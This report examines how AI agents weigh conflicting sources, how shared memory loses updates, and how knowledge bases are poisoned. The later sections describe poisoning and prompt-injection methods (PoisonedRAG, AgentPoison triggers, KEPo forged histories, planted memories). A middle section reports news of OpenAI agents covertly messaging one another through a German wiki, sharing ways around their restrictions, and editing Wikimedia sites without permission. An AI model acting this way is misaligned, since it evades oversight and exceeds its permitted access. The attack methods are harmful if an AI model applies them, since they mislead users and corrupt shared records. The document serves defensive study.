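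Truth discovery would be misleading here because it assumes each question has exactly one true answer. If most of an agent's sources listed Crimea under one country, the program would mark the others as wrong and lower their accuracy scores. It might then give less weight to their reports on road closures. An agent should leave questions of status out of these calculations.

An agent can usually replace a question about disputed status with narrower ones. If a delivery company receives an order for an address in Crimea, its agent needs to know who runs the road checkpoints, which is a matter of fact, and whether sanctions allow the delivery, which depends on the laws that apply to the company. The country name on the label may depend on the carrier and the customer. If someone asks which country Crimea is in, the agent should report that Russia controls it, that the UN General Assembly regards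 it as part of Ukraine, and that OpenStreetMap lists it under both. When an action depends on choosing one legal position, a person at the company should make that choice, preferably before an order arrives.

Some arguments that look political are partly factual. Under the 2014 statement, mappers could change a place's name in Crimea only if most of the signs had changed, the inhabitants used a different name, or the old name had been wrong. A government announcement was not enough. Photographs of road signs could therefore settle which name belongs in the main name tag, even though the wider dispute remains.

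In other cases, the evidence is missing. In 2025, OpenStreetMap mappers fought an edit war over whether a lake on the border between Greece and Albania belongs to one country or both. Apparently nobody has surveyed the border there, and there was no official source that OpenStreetMap could legally use. The map went back to its earlier version. An agent should report that border as unknown rather than disputed, because the two governments had no part in the argument.

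### How do language models handle conflicting documents?

Agents built on language models often don't apply any of these rules explicitly. The model reads all the documents and writes an answer, and researchers have to infer what influenced it.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave GPT-4, an early Claude model and three open models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They counted how often each passage won, meaning that the model's answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding an opening sentence saying the text was about the question made a passage considerably more likely to win. Scientific references and other features that people find persuasive had little effect or made a passage less likely to win.

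The researchers removed web addresses and publication dates and had the models answer yes or no, so the test shows how models respond to the text alone, not whether they can weigh sources. The researchers also found that a model's own rating of how convincing a passage was had little connection with which passage it chose.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how sources affect which of two claims a model favours. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and things, so that the models could not know the answers from training. They attributed each description to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user, and measured how this changed the probability that the models gave each answer.

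The 13 open models, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, had mostly the same preferences. They favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. These preferences are reasonable defaults, but a driver at the bridge may know more than a government agency that last updated its website in March.

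Repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one, even though repetition adds no evidence. An agent would make the same mistake if it counted two copied edits as extra evidence that a bridge is open. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

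The models also tended to choose an answer when they should have declined. One test included the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice because nothing showed which description was right. The three OLMo models gave it an average probability of 1% or less. Qwen 2.5 gave it between 2% and 59%, depending on model size. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

What a model says about which sources it trusts does not reliably predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source type, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between conflicting descriptions.

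Today's best models are newer than these and may handle conflicts better. But Hu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, suggest that newer models also rely heavily on source labels, which anyone who writes to a shared knowledge base may be able to fake.

A designer can tell the model to report disagreements. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt telling the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge any conflicts. This could help a dispatcher who reads the answer, but a routing program still needs a decision on whether to use the bridge.

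The agent's designer could instead have the language model extract each claim with its author, date and evidence, and have ordinary software group probable copies, calculate the odds and compare the costs. Hu and colleagues found little benefit from turning pages into structured records, but their test left the comparison to the language model. With ordinary software making the comparison, an extra copy of "the bridge is open" would not change the result, as long as the software recognised it as a copy.

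## What happens when agents write to the records they share?

Agents that read a shared knowledge base often write to it too. The delivery company's agents leave one another notes about closures and weight limits, and some agents have edited public wikis. Their combined entries can leave a false record even when every agent is right.

### How a correct update disappears

Suppose the company's shared note on a bridge is at version 7 and reads "open, 18-tonne limit". One morning the county lowers the weight limit to 7.5 tonnes and starts closing the bridge at night. A freight agent receives the weight notice, and a night-shift agent receives the closure notice.

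1. The freight agent reads version 7.
2. The night-shift agent also reads version 7.
3. The freight agent saves version 8: "open, 7.5-tonne limit".
4. The night-shift agent, still working from version 7, saves version 9: "open by day, closed at night, 18-tonne limit".

The new weight limit is gone from the record, an error programmers call a lost update. Both agents understood their notices and neither disputes what the other wrote, so the record doesn't look contested. It doesn't look stale either, because its timestamp is only minutes old. An agent planning a lorry's route that afternoon will still read that the bridge can carry 18 tonnes.

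Ordinary programs can read, change and save a record in a few thousandths of a second, which leaves little time for another program to interfere. Language models are much slower. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports a median response time of 131 seconds, and any other agent that reads the record during that time starts from the same version, without the first agent's changes.

In one of Khan's tests, four agents wrote to a single shared record at the same time under a last-write-wins rule. They silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials. Khan designed the test to make the writes collide, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In a larger experiment, four agents made 40 contributions per trial and only 10 survived, because each round of writing kept one agent's work and discarded the work of the other three.

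### Version checks, ordered writes and invalidation notices

Database and processor designers solved this problem decades ago, and developers are now adapting their methods for agents.

With a version check, each write includes the number of the version it is based on, and the server rejects the write if the record has changed since. OpenStreetMap's server does this. In the bridge example, the server would reject the night-shift agent's write because it is based on version 7 and the record is already at version 8. The agent would then read version 8 and add the night closure to it. The check prevents an agent from silently replacing a version newer than the one given in its write, but the agent may still ignore the newer text when it tries again.

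Khan compared S-Bus, a program that manages shared records for agents, with the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. In a test that deliberately created conflicting writes, the three systems rejected all 427,308 of them. A company can therefore get this protection from an ordinary database.

A simple version check covers only the record that an agent is changing. Suppose a planning agent reads the bridge note and then saves tomorrow's routes in a separate file. If someone updates the note in between, the routes may be wrong, but the check allows the write because nobody has changed the route file. S-Bus logs which version of each record an agent has fetched and refuses the write if any of those records has since changed. Khan tested this on agents planning data systems. Agents with an out-of-date view of the shared records made 590 of 639 writes without the log and none of 638 with it.

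The log misses information that an agent remembers from earlier in its conversation and doesn't fetch again. In Khan's main test, fetches made during the same step covered only 26% of the agents' references to shared records. Keeping the log for a whole session covers more, but Khan still puts the true figure below 70%. The check will also pass if an agent names the current version but reasons from an old copy in its prompt.

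Ordered writes avoid collisions by making agents take turns. An agent locks the record, reads it, changes it and releases the lock. If every agent follows this rule, each write builds on the one before. The drawback is that agents have to wait for each other. At 131 seconds each, five agents that need the same record would take about 11 minutes. Khan found that putting one lock on everything made a group of five agents five to ten times slower than locking records separately. Locks also need a time limit, or an agent that crashes while holding one will block the rest.

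Invalidation notices alert agents when their copies of a shared document are out of date. The scheme is already used in computer processors, where each core stores its own copy of some of the machine's memory. When one core changes a value, the others receive a notice that their copies are invalid, and they fetch the new value only if they need it. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies this scheme to documents that agents share. Only one agent at a time may change a document, version numbers only go up, and an agent that has received a notice must fetch the document again before using it. Because a notice can arrive late, the design also limits how many steps an agent can take with a stale copy.

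The main aim of Token Coherence is to save money. Many systems send every agent the full text of a shared document at every step. With five agents, 50 steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens, that comes to about two million tokens, mostly text that hasn't changed. For n agents, S steps and a document that changes W times, Parakhin proves that sending notices instead saves at least this share of the tokens:

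1 − (n + W) / S

With four agents, 40 steps and two changes, the guaranteed token saving is 85%. In Parakhin's simulation, the average saving was 95%. With 20 changes, the guaranteed saving falls to 40%, but the simulated saving was 84%. These savings are possible only if agents fetch documents when they need them. The simulation counted tokens and did not test whether agents made better decisions.

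### Consistent copies can all be wrong

None of these methods involves checking whether the bridge is open. An agent that writes "open" while the bridge is shut can still name the right version, wait its turn and trigger all the right notices. Every other agent will then have the same false record, probably sooner than it would without these methods.

A record can also contain contradictions even when no updates are lost. Khan had four agents write to one shared record at the same time, for tasks such as rebalancing an investment portfolio or updating a patient's file. All 90 final records contained contradictions when the system used version checks, compared with 77 of 90 when it didn't. The checks preserved every agent's work, including one instruction to hold 65% in shares and another to hold 60%. Without the checks, the last write replaced earlier ones, which happened to remove most of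 the conflicting instructions.

A language model judged these records, and nobody had checked its judgments of this kind against people's. Khan nevertheless recommends that agents take turns when they must all write to the same record, and intends S-Bus for teams in which each agent writes to its own record and reads the others'. In 600 runs with such teams, the results were coherent whether or not S-Bus checked for stale reads.

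Another option is to have a language model merge the conflicting texts. Khan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 45 pairs and ran each merge twice. In two thirds of cases, the two merged versions shared less than 60% of their words. The content of the shared record would then depend partly on chance.

### Choosing between agents' claims

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, leave the choice to ordinary software. Their Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT) sits between the agents and their shared memory. When a new claim contradicts a stored one, CRT gives each a score:

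score = (R + C + T) / 3

R is recency, which starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. T is the agent's track record on that subject, which starts at 0.5. C is the strength of the evidence multiplied by its relevance. Strength is 0.90 for a database record, 0.85 for a tool reading, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported statement. CRT ignores how confident the agent says it is.

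CRT keeps the claim with the higher score and archives the other. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps both and leaves the older one in force.

Suppose the memory holds a database record that the county closed a bridge, and an agent then claims without evidence that the bridge has reopened. Both sources have a track record of 0.5, and both claims are fully relevant.

| When the agent makes its claim | Score for "closed" | Score for "reopened" | Result |
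|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.80 | 0.60 | "Closed" wins |
| One day later | 0.63 | 0.60 | CRT keeps both |
| Three days later | 0.51 | 0.60 | "Reopened" wins |

With the default half-life of 24 hours, an unsupported claim scores higher than an official closure after three days. That half-life might suit a traffic jam, but a bridge can stay closed for months. With a half-life of 30 days, the closure would still score higher on the third day, by 0.78 to 0.60. The company would have to set the half-life separately for each type of fact, based on how quickly that type changes.

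Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with last write wins on three sets of conflicting claims: web answers to 495 questions, 3,456 synthetic cases about invented people, and 1,950 cases of rumours on Twitter. An incorrect overwrite means the right answer was among the claims but the method chose a wrong one.

| Claims | Method | Conflicts decided | Right when it decided | Incorrect overwrites, as a share of decisions |
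|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web answers | Last write wins | 89% | 38% | 12.2% |
| Web answers | CRT | 21% | 42% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic cases | Last write wins | 97% | 59% | 23.3% |
| Synthetic cases | CRT | 58% | 69% | 12.7% |
| Rumours | Last write wins | 100% | 16% | Not measured |
| Rumours | CRT | 74% | 18% | Not measured |

CRT clearly reduced incorrect overwrites, but mostly by deciding less often. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only for the synthetic cases, and even there CRT correctly resolved only 40% of all cases, compared with 57% for last write wins. Deciding less often is worthwhile if the company can investigate the undecided cases cheaply, but not if nobody looks at them. Leaving the older claim in force is also risky. If the older claim is "open" and the undecided one is "closed", an agent that reads only the older claim will send a van across without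 seeing any sign of a dispute.

The outcome can still depend on timing. When the researchers replayed the same writes in the same order, CRT always produced the same memory. When agents submitted the writes simultaneously, CRT kept every claim, but the one in force varied from run to run.

### When repetition passes for evidence

Agents also read one another's conclusions, which can make a guess look like an established fact. Suppose a driver mentions that traffic near the bridge "seemed to be moving again":

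1. A dispatch agent guesses that the bridge has reopened and stores a note saying so.
2. A reporting agent reads the note and writes "the bridge has reopened" in the daily summary.
3. A planning agent finds the note and the summary, and stores a third note saying that two sources confirm the reopening.
4. The dispatch agent searches the memory, finds three entries that agree, and treats its own guess as settled.

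Nobody has been to the bridge. If such guesses are right 70% of the time and the odds start even, the formula from the previous section would put the chance that the bridge is open at 70%. Mistaking the three entries for independent reports would raise it to 93%. Websites that copy one another cause the same error, but agents can copy one another within minutes and can end up citing themselves. Schuster and colleagues found that language models tend to favour repeated claims.

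Software can undo the double counting if every note records its provenance, meaning the notes and observations behind it. It can then trace all three entries to the same remark and count that remark once. It can also show the planning agent that the remark was about traffic and didn't mention the bridge.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) call the loss of this history "provenance collapse" in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. It is one of four failures they identify in shared memory. The others are notes that reach agents that aren't allowed to see them, updates that don't reach agents that need them, and contradictions that nobody resolves. Their memory service, MemClaw, stores each note's writer, its source and the earlier notes it came from.

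The researchers tested MemClaw with ArgusFleet, a program they built to use the live service as agents would. It created 50 chains of notes, each with four levels of derivation, and MemClaw correctly identified every writer in all 50. New notes could also reach other agents in about the time of one search. But the researchers were measuring their own service and didn't compare it with any other. MemClaw kept the history in these tests, which helps only if agents or their software check it before counting sources. Summaries that drop the links would also break the chain.

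CRT has rules against repetition as well. An unsupported statement from an agent gets the same 0.30 for evidence however many agents repeat it. Agents can't improve one another's track records by agreeing, because a record changes only when someone outside the system judges a claim right or wrong. CRT also blocks further writes to an entry whose value keeps switching back and forth. But each repetition gets a new timestamp, so an agent that lost the argument about the bridge on Monday could resubmit its unsupported claim on Thursday and win under the default setting. Two writes three days apart probably wouldn't trigger the block.

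Deleting duplicates can also remove corrections. MemClaw rejects new notes that are nearly identical to stored ones, and ArgusFleet found that this filter sometimes rejected a contradicting note before the program that looks for contradictions had checked it. For example, "The bridge is open to lorries" and "the bridge is closed to lorries" differ by one word, so such a filter could reject the correction as a duplicate.

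Everything up to this point assumes that the agents are honest. Khan's guarantees, for example, apply only if no agent lies about which version it read. (The next section covers notes that someone plants to mislead agents.)

### Agents on public wikis

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI filled a nearly abandoned wiki with messages to one another. The wiki, DseWiki, is a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, it is 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used it as a private message board for roughly two months.

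eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* cites a Reuters count of more than 15,000 edits, while independent researchers attributed about 17,000 edits on DseWiki to agents. The agents exchanged answers to their tasks, discussed technical problems and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that Von Arx, one of the researchers, thought it "extremely unlikely" that the company had wanted this.

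These reports describe agents writing messages to each other rather than false articles about programming, but the messages still damaged the wiki as a shared record. By the researchers' count, agents made about 850 edits for every edit of the previous decade, which made the site's real history hard to find. A program that rated pages by their latest edit would have rated DseWiki as unusually well maintained.

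A limit on editing speed might not have helped much. The 17,000 edits over two months average about 280 a day, while OpenStreetMap's original limit let a single new account make 1,000 an hour. The wiki's moderator had to clean up and had already deleted much of the agents' activity by the time the researchers published their findings. The deletions repaired the wiki but also removed part of the public evidence of what the agents had done.

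*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently also OpenAI's, posting messages and sharing data on sites other than DseWiki to communicate with each other. OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and working on a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to a news story carried by Euronext.

These discoveries prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, to search its own sites, and it published its findings on 5 October 2026. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and volunteer editors approve them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents the foundation attributes to OpenAI had made edits without following those rules. Almost all were tests, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes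 the foundation as saying that none appeared on pages "with visibility to general readers". Other edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other websites through it. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service the foundation hosts.

The foundation found no evidence that agents had stolen data or used its sites to coordinate. Its report describes unauthorised attempts and a large volume of traffic, but no known damage to any article.

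However, the agents may have made some of the data stale just by reading it too heavily. They sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia. The foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

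Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained about the work of investigating the activity and finding out who was responsible. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes her as saying the foundation is already paying for the extra traffic. The foundation also warned that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale, which its volunteers and security staff would have to find and undo. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy to identify, so sites like Wikipedia can choose how to deal with them.

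Clear identification would let editors find and reverse everything one operator's agents had written, and let other agents recognise that those edits came from a single source. Some operators may resist being identified. According to Gizmodo, after Wikipedia banned an AI agent in a separate case, the agent's operator objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running it.

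## How does deliberate poisoning of a knowledge base work?

Someone who poisons a knowledge base wants to mislead its readers, which the agents that filled DseWiki with messages don't seem to have been trying to do. A poisoned record works only if the search program retrieves it for the question the attacker cares about and the record then changes the result.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Since an attack needs both, its chance of success is a product:

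P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(result changes, once retrieved)

A false notice that the delivery company's bridge has reopened can affect the agent only if the agent's search returns it and the agent accepts it.

A planted text must be easy to find and must support the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to find but contains no false information, while a search may miss a convincing false article that uses different words from the question. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text one part that matched the question and another that supported the false answer.

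PoisonedRAG tested an attack on a system that answers questions using texts retrieved from a knowledge base. The test used 100 factual questions from each of three collections, with a false answer chosen for each question. Five planted texts per question were added to knowledge bases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. In this version of the attack, the attacker could not see the existing documents or use the model or the search program.

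A comparison on one collection shows why both parts matter.

| What the planted texts contained | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the search program | 99% | 1% |
| A false article only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The false article worked 69% of the time by itself because the search often retrieved it anyway. Ordinary misinformation on a relevant subject can therefore poison a knowledge base, even if its author knows nothing about RAG.

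### Why a tiny share of the corpus is enough

Five texts are about 0.0002% of a knowledge base of 2.7 million, yet they made up almost everything the model read. The search program had discarded the rest. If an attacker plants m texts that all rank above the genuine ones, and the system retrieves k texts, the poisoned share of what the model reads is:

min(m, k) / k

If the system retrieves all five planted texts, they make up 100% of the results when it retrieves five texts and 25% when it retrieves 20, regardless of the size of the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often once the system retrieved more than five texts. But when they tried the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

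The number of genuine documents about the same question matters much more. If only two of the delivery company's million documents mention the bridge, adding another million about other roads would give the agent no extra protection.

Attackers may need fewer than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question and outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's tests.

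### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Zou and colleagues also tried their attack on a simple agent that searches several times and reasons between searches. The agent gave the attacker's answer to 52–72% of the questions. The drop may be partly because the agent writes its own search queries, which would match the planted texts less closely.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended poisoning to agents that act. It attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and one that handles health records. All three look up past examples and imitate them, so the researchers planted examples of the wrong action, such as stopping a car suddenly.

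AgentPoison works only when a request contains a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker chooses in advance. The attacker uses software to find a phrase whose embedding lies far from those of normal requests. The planted examples contain the same phrase, so only requests with the trigger retrieve them. The agents' performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%, which makes the attack hard to notice.

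The paper's introduction reports that the search retrieved planted examples 82% of the time and that the attack had its final effect 63% of the time. By the formula above, a retrieved example therefore worked in about three quarters of cases. (The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%.)

However, the attacker has to get the examples into the knowledge base and then the trigger into the request. The second step is plausible where outsiders write part of the request, as customers do when they add delivery instructions. It is much harder if a dispatcher types the whole request.

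### Timing an edit for a snapshot

A snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when the copying software reached it, including false edits that volunteers may revert within minutes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how often someone could get false edits into a snapshot this way on Wikipedia, which published full copies of its English edition twice a month.

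The researchers estimated the risk without editing any articles. They worked out when past snapshots had copied each article, and how quickly editors had reverted changes between January 2021 and June 2022. They could usually predict the copying time to within about half an hour, and roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. From this they estimated that well-timed edits could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 1% to 25%.

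The 6.5% is an average chance per edit, so an attacker targeting one page would have about a 1 in 15 chance at each snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call the estimate conservative and note that repeated attempts would improve the odds. They also expect blocks and edit limits to keep anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia in practice.

The study was about training data, but a retrieval system built from the same snapshot would contain the same false text until its owner installed a newer snapshot.

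### False entries in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. An agent can query it directly, so an attacker's entries don't have to outrank other documents in a similarity search. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a working graph of computer code with about 42 million nodes. They added 19 false nodes in five scenarios and removed them afterwards.

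The main scenario used three nodes to make it look as though a program cleaned users' input before passing it to a database, which would close a common security hole. Before the poisoning, the agent correctly reported that it could not confirm that the input was cleaned.

The researchers then gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the poisoned entries, and asked each model 30 times whether the hole was closed. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false entries in the other 269. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers added caveats. If those don't count as acceptances, its rate falls to 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%. Repeating the test with a live database gave the same pattern.

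Several details changed the result:

- When the researchers asked for a general security analysis instead of a yes-or-no answer, three models accepted the false claim in 3%, 7% and 55% of trials. They mostly hedged, which is different from detecting the poison.
- Clumsy entries with suspicious names fooled none of the three models tested, while competent ones fooled all three every time.
- Entries that recommended plainly insecure code succeeded in at most 20% of trials, because the models recognised the code as bad practice.
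- GPT-5.1 never accepted the data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always accepted it when it came from a tool.

The 100% figure mainly shows how completely an agent can depend on a single database. The models had one source and no evidence against it. A human analyst might well have believed the same entries, though Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test people.

### What can the agent check?

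In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied what an agent needs to reject a planted claim. They used AI agents that look for security flaws in software, guided by a library of 8,651 write-ups of earlier cases. For each task, they planted one false write-up. They counted the attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in that write-up.

The agents reliably rejected claims they could check against the code in front of them. When the code didn't settle a claim, whether a model accepted it depended on what the model had learned in training, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Every model accepted claims about how other software behaves while running, which the agents could neither check in the code nor judge from training.

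Tests on 11 real security flaws showed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 rejected the false write-ups about three famous flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021. It accepted those about seven of the eight flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and rejected the eighth because it had enough background knowledge of the software involved.

This explanation is partly circular, because the researchers used the agents' behaviour to help decide how to group the claims about real flaws. In many tests, they also gave the planted write-up directly to the model. In the full tests, where the agent searched for itself, they removed correct write-ups on the same subject when necessary. The results therefore apply best to cases where the planted write-up is the only guidance available.

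On the morning after a storm, for example, a delivery agent could check a false claim about a bridge's location against its map. But if the false claim were that engineers had inspected the bridge overnight, the agent would have nothing to compare it with, and the model's training data wouldn't cover such a recent event.

### Falsehoods disguised as updates

Genuine documents normally make poisoning harder because they contradict the false claim. An attacker can avoid this by presenting the false claim as a later development. In one scenario, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues edited an existing node so that a security hole seemed to have been fixed. Three models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of trials, even when they saw the old version next to the new one. Programmers often fix code, so the change looked like an ordinary update.

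*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack built around this idea. It targets GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model first turns the documents into a knowledge graph. Software then groups related nodes into communities, and the system searches this graph instead of the original text. Earlier attacks work less well on GraphRAG because a planted text tends to form a small cluster with few links to anything the search would find.

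KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) starts from the system's current answer and treats it as true. It then invents a chain of events leading from that answer to the falsehood, and gives the falsehood a later date. It also invents some earlier background.

This helps with both conditions. The planted text mentions the same people, places and events as the genuine documents, so the software links it to those documents in the graph and the search finds them together. The model then reads a dated sequence of events and treats the last one as current.

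Suppose the county has closed the bridge and several genuine notices confirm it. A forged record stating only that the bridge is open would contradict all of them, but an attacker can avoid this by forging a record stating that the bridge closed and later reopened. The genuine notices then look out of date, and each one the agent finds supports the first half of the forged story.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read a text X:

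PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to all of Y, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens. A flat contradiction of a known fact has a high perplexity. The paper argues that a forged history has a lower one because each step follows naturally from the last.

Part of this reduction is arithmetic. Suppose a falsehood of ten tokens has a probability of 2^(−100), which gives a perplexity of 2^10, or 1,024. Suppose ten tokens of invented history are then added in front of it, and they make the falsehood certain to follow. Even if the history is as improbable as the falsehood was, the 20 tokens together have a probability of 2^(−100). The perplexity falls to 2^5, or 32, because the same improbability is averaged over twice as many tokens.

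The experiments are stronger evidence. They used questions about stories, medicine and general facts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. The table gives average success rates for KEPo and two older attacks. Local search looks for individual nodes and links related to the question, while global search ranks summaries of whole communities. LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 also build graphs from documents.

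| System under attack | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 54% | 72% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Plain RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The invented history accounts for much of KEPo's success. On the story questions, using LightRAG's local search, the full attack succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 37% without the chains of events before and after the true fact, the same rate as PoisonedRAG. KEPo had no advantage on plain RAG, where the simpler attacks already worked well.

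None of these systems was described as ranking documents by date, so the results show only how models respond to a sequence of events in the text. But a system that prefers recent records would probably be more exposed to this attack. Scoring older pages lower would move the genuine closure notices down the ranking, and a last-write-wins rule would let the forged reopening replace them. A memory system designed to detect implied changes might mark the true record as stale.

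The agent can't solve this by distrusting every record that follows KEPo's pattern, because a genuine reopening notice has the same form. It also accepts that the bridge was closed and reports that this has changed. An agent that ignored such notices would never learn that any bridge had reopened. To tell the two apart, it needs evidence from outside the text, such as who issued the notice. (The next section covers defences.)

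### Planted memories

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory without direct access to it, by planting text in something the agent reads. The text is often an instruction rather than a false fact, and planting one is called prompt injection. If the agent stores the instruction, it can affect tasks long after the agent has finished with the original document. For example, a single email could leave an assistant with a false record of where its user wants invoices sent.

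*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five memory systems, used with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, would store a planted instruction. The agent met the instruction during its first task, then moved on to others, such as banking, travel booking and office work. Four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in about 98% of runs or more, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%.

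Storage alone had little effect. One memory system, A-MEM, retrieved the instruction in 90% of later tasks, and it changed the agent's behaviour in 23% of those, or 21% overall. Graphiti stored the instruction just as often but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, and the attack affected 8% overall. When the researchers had another model refine the instruction for each memory system, the share of affected tasks rose to between 9% and 46%.

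The refined instructions also spread, because an agent that followed one might record what it had done and so create another note with the same content. When agents retrieved poisoned entries in later tasks, at least one entry was such a note in 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the system. Several matching notes can make an instruction look established, as happens when agents repeat one another's guesses.

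The attack weakened when the researchers loaded each system with about 50 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from different fields. The planted instruction then affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta, which had been the most vulnerable system in the earlier test. But a low rate per task can still add up, and with Memora the instruction affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

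### Has poisoning caused harm outside the laboratory?

In June 2026, an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax Poisoned Its Search* (2026) attributed the error to an online hoax about politicians dying of the disease. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) blamed coordinated groups that plant misinformation for AI systems to collect. It described a Reddit community on the subject that had gained 46,000 followers since January.

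Few genuine web pages are likely to mention both Trump and rabies, so a search for the two together could return mostly the hoax about his death, even though countless other pages would show that he was alive. In the PoisonedRAG tests, the planted texts crowded out everything else in the same way.

The incident is evidence that planted text can reach a public AI product, but not that the text led to a harmful action, because the summary only answered a question and readers could easily check the claim.

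People have also tried to plant memories in real assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compare ten types of attack and mark only this one as seen "in the wild". A planted instruction shows that someone tried to manipulate the assistant. To establish harm, an investigator would also have to show that the assistant followed the instruction and that somebody lost something as a result.

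*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists three "production incidents", including a web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory, but it describes each as something an attacker can do and names no victim or loss. It also cites a 98.2% success rate for a memory attack called MINJA, which is how often the planted records entered the memory. MemoryDojo's results show that planted records can enter an agent's memory much more often than they change what it does.

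### What the tests assume

Laboratory tests usually measure an attack's success rate with the poisoned text already in the knowledge base. A real attacker must first get it there and keep it there until the agent reads it. If an attack works 97% of the time once its text is in the knowledge base, but the single timed Wikipedia edit needed to insert that text has a 6.5% chance of working, the overall chance of success is about 6%.

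Getting write access is easy on a public wiki or map and harder in a company's private files. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can add records to the agent's memory or knowledge base. Its trigger search also uses the internals of an embedding model, although the resulting triggers worked on other embedding models too. Oracle Poisoning requires permission to change the graph. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, any logged-in user could do this through the agent's tools. This was possible because everyone's tools shared one database account, a weakness that a company can have without knowing it.

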